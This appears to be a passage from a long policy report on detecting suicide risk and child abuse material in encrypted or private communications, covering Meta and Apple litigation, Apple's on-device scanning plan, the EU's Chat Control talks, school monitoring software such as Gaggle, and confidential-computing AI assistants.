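In July 2026, Judge Joanna Kishner granted the state's motion in part. She found it reasonably likely that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Messenger's encryption and left out important facts, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026). Her injunction bars Meta from misleading Nevadans under 18 about the encryption's safety, but it doesn't require Meta to turn encryption off. A trial should follow in early 2028.

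Meta had also argued that the Nevada courts had no jurisdiction over it, and that the First Amendment and Section 230 barred the state's claims. Section 230 is a federal law that protects online companies from many claims over users' content. Nevada's Supreme Court refused to end the cases on those grounds, and Meta (2026) has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review them.

### Encrypting after years of detection

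Much of the states' evidence came from Meta's earlier scanning. Meta's 27 million reports indicate how much a company may stop seeing when it encrypts messages, and Nevada could compare tips from before and after the change. Nobody can do the same for iMessage because Apple encrypted it from the start. A company that encrypts late therefore looks worse than one that encrypted early, even if its users are no less safe.

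Courts should be careful not to punish the company for starting detection late, since that would discourage new messaging companies from ever starting it. Encrypting everyone's messages for security is unlikely to count as willful blindness.

It is fairer to criticize what Meta told users. The privacy promise "Nobody else can read your messages" can be true even if "your child is safer here" is false. A company that stops scanning messages can say plainly which dangers it will no longer detect and how users can report them. Doing so doesn't reduce users' privacy, and it lets parents decide whether the added privacy is worth the loss of detection.

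The Messenger example is less reassuring for chatbots. When Meta stopped reading private messages, the person at the other end could still answer, call for help or report what they had read. If a chatbot company gives up the ability to read its users' conversations, the chatbot is the only other party to them.

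## Scanning on the user's device: Apple's photo plan and the EU proposal

A company that can't read messages on its servers could still check them on the user's phone, before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. This is called on-device or client-side scanning. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for child sexual abuse images this way. Nine months later, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging companies to do something similar. Apple gave up its plan, and the EU's negotiators have provisionally dropped that part of the proposal. Both plans concerned child abuse, and only some of the arguments about them apply to suicide.

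### How Apple's design would have worked

In 2021, Apple held the keys to the photos people stored in its iCloud service, so it could have scanned them on its own servers, as Google and Meta do. It chose a more complicated design that was meant to tell Apple nothing about people without a collection of known abuse images. Apple (2021) described the steps in a review of the plan's security:

1. Child safety organizations would supply perceptual hashes of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture that stays the same if someone resizes or crops it. Apple would keep only the hashes that at least two organizations, under different governments, had each supplied.
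2. Apple would encrypt the list, or "blind" it, and include it in the operating system it sends to every user worldwide.
3. When someone uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash and compare it with the blinded list. Software on the phone couldn't tell whether the two matched. It would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the hidden result and a low-resolution copy.
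4. Apple could read the vouchers only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Even then, it could read only the vouchers for matching photos.
5. Apple would check the copies with a second, independent hash, and then its staff would look at them. If they confirmed that the images showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to a child safety organization.

The threshold was a mathematical limit as well as a company rule. The phone would split a secret key into shares and put one in each voucher. Each share would work like a point on a curve. It takes two points to fix a straight line, and it would take about 30 to fix this curve, so an account with fewer matches would give Apple too few shares to work out the key. The phone would also add dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

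Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of about 33. If errors are independent, a person with 5 million photos would expect five false matches at that rate, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Real errors aren't fully independent, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches from a single coincidence. The second hash and the human review were partly meant to catch the first hash's false matches.

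### Why Apple withdrew it

Apple postponed the plan about a month after announcing it and canceled it in December 2022. That month, it began offering optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. Apple said companies could protect children without combing through people's personal data. In 2023, its director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, gave fuller reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for Apple to detect abuse images. He argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance of other types.

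This reversed the position in Apple's 2021 review, which had argued that the company's design prevented such misuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) had given reasons similar to Neuenschwander's. Its 14 authors include well-known computer security experts such as Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography.

Their main objection is that on-device scanning is easy to extend. The software compares photos with a list and works equally well whatever the list contains. A government could require the list to include pictures of banned religious leaders. A software update could extend the scanning from photos to text, or from uploads to everything on the phone. In an early example from 2009, China required new PCs to include Green Dam, a program it advertised as a pornography filter. Green Dam also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of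 a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Apple had anticipated much of this. It promised to refuse government requests to add other images, to let outside auditors check the list, and to send everyone the same software so that it couldn't target one country or person. Its best defense was human review, because a government that slipped a protest photo onto the list would also have to make Apple's reviewers report it. But Abelson and colleagues replied that two governments can collude, as Russia and Belarus might, and that Apple had given in to governments before. It had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centers run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

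The strength of this objection depends on what Apple could already do. A government that can force Apple to change its scanner could also force it to search the iCloud photos it holds the keys to, so the new design added little power over those photos. The objection is very strong for files that never leave the phone or that Apple can't read, because on-device scanning would be a new way to search them.

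Critics also objected that putting the scanner on every phone lets attackers study it. Programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software within about two weeks, and others soon produced innocent images with the same hashes as unrelated pictures. Someone could send such images to a journalist to make the scanner raise a false alarm. Apple's second hash would probably have stopped many of these attacks, because Apple planned to keep it secret on its servers.

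### Communication Safety

Apple announced a second feature, Communication Safety, at the same time and kept it. It uses a classifier on a child's phone to detect nudity in images the child is about to view or send. It blurs the image and asks whether the child wants to continue. The classifier doesn't compare the image with any list, and Apple doesn't find out that the warning appeared. The feature began in Messages and now also covers AirDrop, FaceTime and shared photos.

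A classifier is much less accurate than a hash at recognizing a particular picture, but accuracy matters less here. If the classifier mistakes a beach photo for nudity, the child sees an unnecessary warning and taps past it. Apple likewise said in its 2021 review that the risk from false positives is small because no data "automatically or silently leaves the device".

The original plan included one exception. If a child under 13 continued past two warnings, and the parents had asked for alerts, the phone would notify the parents without sending them the image. Apple dropped these alerts before releasing the feature. Critics had worried that the alerts could expose gay or transgender children to hostile parents. Abelson and colleagues made a similar objection and added that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives, so the alert may go to the person the child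 needs protection from.

### West Virginia's lawsuit

On 19 February 2026, West Virginia's Attorney General sued Apple for failing to detect abuse images in iCloud. The complaint, *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026), accuses the company of putting its reputation for privacy before child safety. It alleges defective design, negligence, public nuisance and breaches of the state's consumer protection law. The state wants damages and an order requiring Apple to introduce effective detection.

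The most damaging evidence is a 2020 exchange of messages in which Eric Friedman, Apple's head of fraud prevention, wrote that Apple's service was "the greatest platform for distributing child porn" and that it had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say". The messages sound like an admission of willful blindness, although Friedman wasn't referring to any particular user and courts have usually required more than general knowledge. In its complaint, West Virginia also accuses Apple of "deliberate indifference", which resembles the looser test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Global-Tech*. The state may not need to prove willful blindness, since negligence and defective design don't require proof that Apple knew about a particular image.

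The state also points out that Apple made 267 reports of abuse material in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. These numbers are better evidence of how little Apple searches than of how much abuse material each company holds, because a company that doesn't search will find almost nothing. Encryption can't fully explain why Apple searches so little, because Apple can still read the iCloud photos of users who haven't turned on optional end-to-end encryption.

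In reply, Apple pointed to features that protect children from nude images and said that it was "innovating every day to combat ever-evolving threats", according to Claims Journal's *West Virginia Sues Apple, Saying iCloud Distributed ‘Child Porn’* (2026). One of these features, Communication Safety, doesn't address the state's main complaint because it does nothing about adults who store abuse images. The state also criticizes the feature for letting a child view the image anyway and for having no button to report it. In Australia, Apple has responded to new online safety laws by adding a button that lets children report nude images to the company.

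A federal court has sent West Virginia's case against Apple back to the state's courts, and Apple has filed notice that it will appeal, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. Apple won a similar case in California, brought by two people using the names Amy and Jessica over abuse images on iCloud. On 14 July 2026, Judge Noël Wise permanently dismissed their proposed class action under Section 230. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that she found no existing law requiring companies to look for such material and left it to lawmakers to fix the problem.

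The order West Virginia wants may create a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that a state compels to scan may count as the state's agent. People whom Apple reported could then ask courts to exclude the evidence. Companies that scan voluntarily mostly avoid this problem.

### The European Union's regulation

European law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a messaging company needs legal permission to scan even the messages it can read. In 2021, the EU granted a temporary exemption for companies that look for child sexual abuse.

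The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 went much further. It would have let authorities order a service to search for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services, which in practice would have had to scan on users' devices. Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control".

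The European Parliament's 2023 position allowed scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The Council, which represents the member states, couldn't agree on a position until November 2025, when it abandoned compulsory scanning and proposed making the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent.

Meanwhile, the temporary permission lapsed in April 2026. The EU restored it in July, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports. It lasts until April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Companies may therefore scan other messages for child abuse, but EU law doesn't require them to.

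The negotiators have also provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent regulation, but they still disagree about the other privacy issues. The Council wants to let companies scan all their users voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A round of talks at the end of September did not settle the dispute (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By 18 November, at least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to limit it to known images and specific users, with prior approval. The next round is due on 8 December.

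The compulsory version would be more private for most people, since a company that scans voluntarily may check everyone, while an order that names suspects leaves other users alone. But the Parliament's approach wouldn't help much with suicide, because someone has to suspect a person before a judge can approve a search. Sophie Rottenberg's family and therapist didn't know how much danger she was in, so nobody would have asked for an order. (The EU's temporary exemption wouldn't help either. It covers only child sexual abuse, so it doesn't permit a messaging company to scan for suicidal messages.)

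### From known images to new sentences

Apple's design depended on reviewers being able to check whether a photo was a copy of a picture on the list, and having such a picture is illegal almost regardless of the owner's reasons. Suicidal speech is lawful, and people phrase it differently each time. The same sentence could come from someone in danger, a songwriter or a friend asking how to answer a worrying message. A list of hashes can't match a sentence that nobody has written before, so a company would need a classifier, and its reviewers often couldn't tell whether the classifier was right.

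A threshold of 30 wouldn't fix this. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, which is 10,000 times the error rate Apple assumed for photos. Someone who sends 3,000 harmless messages, or 100 a week for about seven months, can expect 30 false flags and has a slightly better than even chance of reaching the threshold. A person who is in danger might write about it only once and never reach it. Apple could accept missing people with a few abuse images because it was looking for collections, but a company trying to prevent suicides can't wait for someone to send many worrying messages.

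Words without context are especially unreliable signals. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words that the EU police agency Europol used to look for crimes involving drugs and guns. They warn that running such a list on every phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. They also expect more errors in languages for which engineers have few harmless examples, and a suicide classifier could have the same weakness. In the EU debate, grooming is the closest parallel to suicide because detecting it also means interpreting new text. Negotiators haven't agreed whether companies may look for grooming, which France and Hungary have called a red line.

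Detecting suicide risk also has a different purpose from detecting abuse images. The owner of an abuse image is a suspect and the child needs protection, which is why Apple took such care to hide matches from the user's own phone. With suicide, the person detected is usually the one who needs help, so there is no reason to hide the result from them. Abelson and colleagues distinguish antivirus software, which protects the user, from on-device scanning, which "acts against the user". A private warning about suicide is closer to antivirus software, at least if the user can switch it off. A report to the police is much closer to the scanning these researchers fear, and when the user threatens nobody else, it is harder to justify than a report about abuse images.

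### Warnings and reports

There is a good case for accepting on-device warnings while rejecting on-device reports. If the phone shows a crisis line and sends nothing, the company learns nothing, the police don't visit anyone by mistake, and a court has no log to demand. If the warning is mistaken, the user can ignore it. The main drawback is that nobody else learns of the danger, so a warning can't help someone who dismisses it and tells no one.

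Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds whoever the software notifies, even if that is only the user. This seems too broad. Some of their objections still apply when only the user is warned. The scanner would add code that could have bugs, and an abusive partner looking over the user's shoulder could see the crisis line on the screen. But their comparison with wiretapping depends on someone else learning what the user wrote, and so does their warning that companies would have to assess millions of messages if one in a thousand triggered a false alarm.

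The more serious worry is that warnings could turn into reports. Once a phone can detect suicidal messages, the company needs only a small update to alert a parent, an employer or the police. Abelson and colleagues expect this kind of expansion, writing that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them."

There is a real risk that scanning will expand, but political opposition has sometimes prevented it. Apple removed the parental alerts from Communication Safety, and years later the feature still sends nothing without the user's agreement. Australia's law led Apple to add a way to report images, but the child decides whether to use it. In Europe, a temporary permission from 2021 has been extended, with one gap, and will reach its seventh year if it runs until 2028. But the EU has retreated from compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, the part of the 2022 proposal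 that most alarmed its critics.

Companies can make the change harder by running the classifier in a part of the phone that has no network access, storing no scores, and sending every user the same software so that researchers would notice an update. These measures resemble some that Apple promised in 2021, and a later version of the software could undo them. A law banning automatic reports from such classifiers would bind companies more firmly, though a legislature could repeal it after a tragedy.

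For suicide, the pressure may come more from lawsuits than from governments. Suppose a phone showed someone a crisis line 40 times before they died. Their family might ask why the company had built software that detected the danger but alerted no one, much as the Raines ask about OpenAI's flags. The company's best answer would be that it had told users from the start that the warnings were private and had given them a simple way to contact someone they trusted. That answer would be less convincing if the user was a child.

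## What follows an alert: school monitoring software and Samaritans Radar

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts. Unlike a private warning on a phone, which only the user sees, this software alerts adults to anything worrying. It has sent so many alerts that there is now some evidence of what happens next, though the evidence is much better on false alarms than on lives saved.

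### How schools scan students' accounts

Roughly 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to track about 6 million students, according to Fortune (2025). Its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Bark. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 such companies from purchasing records and an index of educational technology, and analyzed their websites. Twelve of the companies said they monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. Ten said they use AI to flag content, but only six said they have people check the flags. Four give each student a "wellness" or "risk" score.

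The companies' websites are an imperfect guide to what they do. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes two rounds of human review. Software first flags emails, documents, chats and calendar entries. One reviewer reads the flagged item and dismisses it or passes it to a second, who decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school's chosen contacts about concerns that aren't urgent and phones them about those that are. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to visit the child's home.

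Gaggle deletes harmless material after 30 days but may keep a record of an incident until the student leaves the district. Its privacy page says in one place that Gaggle doesn't monitor students' web browsers and in another that it monitors web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

A school is much better placed than OpenAI to act on an alert, because it knows the student's name, address and parents, and has staff who can talk to the student the next morning. Littleton, a Colorado district that lost six students to suicide in four years, has a full-time employee to investigate alerts, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025). Many schools can't afford to hire someone for this.

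### How many alerts are right

Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, according to data the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's work for nudity, but the students used their own copies to show that there was none.

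If about a third of the alerts were correct, the share is well below the 71% in the earlier illustration of human review, even though Gaggle says its reviewers remove false positives before alerting a school. Those roughly 400 correct alerts also cover bullying, drugs and other problems, so the number about suicide would be much smaller. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means fifty, that would be about 4% of the 1,200 alerts, though the officials may have been counting over a longer period.

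The officials' judgments aren't a perfect standard either, because officials could have dismissed a student who was in danger but good at reassuring adults. The data also can't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed.

Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, in one year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. These shares could be realistic, since about 20% of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide, but nobody has shown that Gaggle is flagging those students. The arts students may just write more about dark subjects, since it would be surprising if they were in so much more danger than everyone else.

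The number of alerts depends heavily on how a product works and who receives them. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, uses a free version of Bark that has produced hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 per student, more than any small school could investigate. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received fewer than 500 alerts in four years.

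### Police at the door

Gaggle says it contacts the police in 0.41% of incidents. It also says that incidents are 0.0036% of the items it scans and that it scanned about 10 billion items in a school year. If these figures describe the same year, they imply 360,000 incidents and about 1,500 requests for police visits.

That total leaves out the alerts that schools send to the police themselves. The research organization RAND studied the software in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). Its researchers, who interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, wrote in Time that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays, when the staff who know the student are off work and can't read them. Gaggle sells an optional after-hours service that notifies local authorities of imminent threats.

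These visits can turn out very differently. In Neosho, Missouri, a police officer woke Angel Cholka before dawn and asked to check on her 16-year-old daughter, Madi. Cholka hadn't known that software was tracking what Madi typed on her school laptop, according to KFF Health News' *AI Has The Ability To Save Kids’ Lives*. Madi had already begun a suicide attempt, and they took her to a hospital. In another case, police questioned a girl at home about words from a poem she had written years earlier. The visit left her badly shaken, and her mother called it one of the worst experiences of her life, as quoted in Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*.

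Some districts now intervene only during the school day because home visits caused so much controversy, according to CIRICS's *Spying on students to prevent suicide*. Talmage Clubbs, Neosho's head of counseling, was reluctant to switch the system off even for the summer, saying, "If you turn it off, someone could die."

The alerts in Polk County led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. As with Facebook's wellness checks, the total doesn't show how many of these people were in danger. Hospitalization isn't always the safe choice, either. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary commitment. Some doctors commit many more people than others, and which doctor a person sees is largely a matter of chance, so the study could estimate the effect of hospitalization in borderline cases.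 In those cases, hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The result may not apply to schoolchildren, and it doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, but a sensitive classifier will mostly add borderline cases.

Crisis lines face the same decision with better information, because a counselor can ask questions. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the American national crisis line from people counselors judged to be at imminent risk. The counselors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A school that forwards an automatic alert to the police skips the conversation that usually made it unnecessary to send help without the caller's cooperation.

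The police may also treat a student as a suspect. A 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing "Mexico's" in a chat that Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". Although the company can choose whom it alerts, it can't control how they respond. A teacher told RAND's researchers about a similar problem with mental health alerts, in which the teacher's school suspended a struggling student instead of arranging counseling.

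### Counting rescues

Some credible accounts describe alerts that helped. In a letter to U.S. senators, Gaggle (2021) described a Friday evening when a high school principal, Chris Taylor, received an alert about a student while the school's records system was down. He went to the school with the assistant principal and the police chief to find the parents' phone number on paper. They reached the student's mother, who found her daughter just before a suicide attempt. K-12 Dive reports that school staff also told RAND about cases where the tools had helped.

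Gaggle's totals are much less credible. The company says it helped save 1,408 students' lives in the 2020–21 school year, and EFF cites a claim of 5,790 from 2018 to 2023. According to Education Week (2021), the 1,408 figure came from districts' reports or from flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Gaggle could therefore count a student who wrote down a plan as a life saved, whether or not the student would have acted on it.

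The figure of 1,408 lives saved in a year could be far too high. About 3,000 of the roughly 42 million Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year. At that rate, one would expect about 430 suicides a year among 6 million students, even if all of them were in that age group. To save 1,408 lives, Gaggle would have needed students who were more than three times as likely as average to die by suicide, and would have had to prevent every one of those deaths. The true number could still be in the dozens or low hundreds, which would be an excellent reason to use the software.

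### Samaritans Radar

Schools send alerts to people with some responsibility for the student. In October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity known for its confidential helpline, launched an app that instead sent alerts to anyone on Twitter who signed up. The app, Samaritans Radar, scanned tweets by the people a subscriber followed for phrases suggesting suicidal thoughts. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber without asking the tweet's author for permission or telling them about the alert.

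Samaritans suspended Radar nine days after its launch, following an outcry over privacy. The app emailed subscribers to flag a tweet's author as possibly suicidal, and the author had no say in it. The app's best defense was that subscribers could already read the tweets, but the emails made them more likely to notice a sad remark they could easily have overlooked among hundreds of others.

People also signed themselves up to receive alerts, so a recipient could be a close friend, but could also be a stalker, a bully or a former partner. Prothro (2025), in *Social Media Suicide Watch*, compares the danger to the case of Conrad Roy, an American teenager whose girlfriend encouraged him to kill himself. No app was involved in that case, since Roy had confided in her. Even a well-meaning follower might not know what to say. Facebook avoided this problem three years later by sending its alerts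 to trained reviewers first.

Prothro proposes that an app alert the person who wrote the post, suggest a helpline or someone they trust, and contact professionals only with prior permission. OpenAI's Trusted Contact follows much of this model. Radar closed too quickly to show whether its alerts helped anyone, so its failure is evidence about who should receive alerts, not about detection.

### Parents and other recipients

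When a child may be at risk, a parent is the obvious person to alert. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that between 35% and 43% of young people who have had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves never tell their parents. The study surveyed 217 parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors a child's phone. About 32% said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk, and about 72% said it had brought them closer to their child. Common reactions included talking with the child and telling them they were loved.

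This is the most encouraging evidence on alerts to families, but it comes from a favorable group. The parents had paid for the app, volunteered for the survey, and answered within two weeks of the alert. The researchers left out parents who weren't concerned by what they read, including 73 of the 290 who completed most of the survey. That suits a study of how parents react to a perceived danger, but it removes many of the false alarms. The researchers also didn't ask the children whether *they* felt closer.

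Some children have good reasons to keep a parent from knowing. RAND researchers cite reports that monitoring software disproportionately flags the searches of gay and transgender students and can out them to school officials. Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle after an alert outed a student, according to Newsday. An alert can also reach people who were never meant to see it. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about Gaggle, the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password.

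*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that involves the student before any alert. When its classifier detects possible danger, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks standard questions about severity, gives a crisis line and helps write a safety plan, while the system notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to make sure.

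The question takes almost no effort to ask and should prevent many false alarms about homework or song lyrics. It isn't the same as consent, because a student who says yes can't stop the school from finding out. But the student at least knows that someone is asking, whereas Madi Cholka's mother did not.

### Do people stop confiding?

Students in Lawrence learned to ask one another, "Will this get Gaggled?" before writing an email or a presentation, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 58% of students agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of online monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. The questions weren't specifically about suicide, and a student who avoids a school laptop may talk to a friend instead. But the searches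 and messages that students now avoid could be the ones that would show the software that a student is in danger.

Research on doctors is more precise, though it addresses a slightly different question. Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. Hearing either promise raised the share of students willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. But only 62% said they would return to the doctor who explained the exceptions, compared with 72% for the doctor who promised complete confidentiality.

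These were reactions to an imaginary visit, but they suggest that an honest, limited promise is better than saying nothing. That is a reason for a chatbot company to explain in advance when it will alert someone.

Lothen-Kline and colleagues (2003) got a less reassuring result in a health study of young adolescents. Partway through, they had to change the consent form to say that they would tell parents about suicidal thoughts. The share of participants reporting such thoughts fell from roughly 8% to 1%. If the warning caused the whole drop, it silenced nearly 90% of those who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts. By the formula used for mandatory escalation, alerts would then have to prevent about seven times as many suicides as conversation does by itself.

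That is probably too pessimistic for chatbots. The researchers compared successive groups and didn't assign the forms at random. Someone who confides in ChatGPT also gets an answer, which is a reason to be honest that a questionnaire doesn't offer.

Adults also hide suicidal thoughts to avoid being hospitalized. Blanchard and Farber (2020) questioned 66 therapy patients who had concealed such thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalized. Many said they trusted professionals less afterward, and some had since concealed suicidal feelings. An unwanted intervention can therefore lead someone who had been willing to talk about suicidal thoughts to hide them, and a count of successful rescues doesn't include this harm.

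### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, claiming that its monitoring violates their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Unlike OpenAI, a public school is part of the government, so it can face such claims.

The district later replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the switch, and argued that it should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026, and let the main claims against the district continue while dismissing the school board, two administrators and the claims of students who had graduated, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

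The law on school searches could favor either the schools that use monitoring software or the students who challenge it. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed schools to search students without a warrant if the school had reasonable grounds. A school that scans everyone does so without grounds to suspect anyone in particular. But the Court later upheld drug tests of student athletes, and then of students in other extracurricular activities, without individual suspicion. It stressed that the schools didn't give the results to the police. A district that sends suicide alerts to officers at night may therefore have a weaker case than one that sends them only to counselors.

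Lawrence also says it monitors students to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act. That law requires schools to filter harmful content and have a policy of monitoring what minors do online, but it expressly doesn't require them to track any identifiable user.

The district has been reluctant to discuss its monitoring. Student journalists waited months for records about the switch to ManagedMethods, and Vratil found that the district hadn't acted in good faith. *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2026) quotes her calling the district's response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. The plaintiffs also allege that the district broke a promise to exempt student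 journalists from the scanning. A jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027.

### What nobody has measured

No study has measured whether alerts reduce deaths by suicide. RAND's researchers found no study that had followed up flagged students to learn whether they were at risk, or checked how many at-risk students the software had missed.

Research that uses the companies' data can look more conclusive than it is. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a 2021 study of students monitored by Bark, compared 227 students who had set off a severe suicide or self-harm alert with others who hadn't, to see which earlier online problems predicted an alert. The outcome measured was the alert, not a suicide attempt or a death, so the study can help predict which students Bark will flag but doesn't show whether flagging helps them.

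Suicide is rare enough to make a proper trial difficult. At about 7 deaths per 100,000 teenagers a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 5 million students in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths. In practice they would need more, because students in the same district resemble each other. No single district could run a trial that large, but Gaggle alone covers about 6 million students. Introducing its software at randomly chosen times over several years could have produced a useful estimate without permanently withholding it from anyone.

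Smaller studies could answer part of the question. Researchers could compare students whose risk scores fell just above the threshold for an alert with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. Such a study would need far fewer students if it measured hospital visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths. It could also record whether the flagged students got care, whether police visited them and whether they kept confiding in anyone. The companies would have to share their scores, and schools would have to ask families for permission to link the scores to medical records.

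## AI assistants whose operators cannot read the conversations

School monitoring companies scan what students write and pass some of it to adults. Several technology companies, by contrast, now offer AI assistants whose conversations even the company running the model can't read. The assistant can still respond to someone who writes about suicide, but the company can't review the conversation or tell anyone about it unless it has built in an exception.

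### How a server can answer text its operator can't read

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that ordinary encryption leaves data unprotected in memory while a program works on it. Anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there. Homomorphic encryption could in theory let a model do its calculations on text that stays encrypted throughout, but Proton, the Swiss company behind the Lumo assistant, says this would be far too slow.

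Confidential computing solves the problem with hardware. The processor encrypts the program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the tools that administrators use. The details vary between companies, but a question to the model goes through roughly these steps:

1. The user's device asks the server to prove what software it is running. The server's hardware measures the software as it loads, which produces a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip. This proof is called remote attestation.
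2. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
3. If they do match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated software can decrypt it.
4. The software decrypts the prompt inside the isolated hardware, and the model writes an answer. A safety classifier can run there too.
5. The software encrypts the answer, sends it to the device and erases its working memory.

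With an ordinary server, users have to trust the company's promise that nobody looks at their chats. Attestation lets a user's device check what software the server is running and refuse to send anything to software that would keep a copy. This is only useful if somebody independent has examined the approved software, which is why some companies publish it.

### What users still have to trust

Users still have to trust the companies that make the chips, such as Nvidia and AMD. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a private chat run on Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor to support confidential computing. The researchers had to rent the H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used closed-source software, so they had to trust Microsoft as well.

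Attestation also proves only which program is running, and that program could have a bug that leaks data. The company usually also writes the app that checks the program's fingerprint, so a bad update could skip the check. Even if everything works, the size and timing of encrypted messages can sometimes reveal the topic of a conversation.

Physical access is a harder problem because the company that users want protection from may own the data center. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from recent servers. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Chipmakers generally don't promise to stop such attacks, so users also depend on the data center's locks and auditors.

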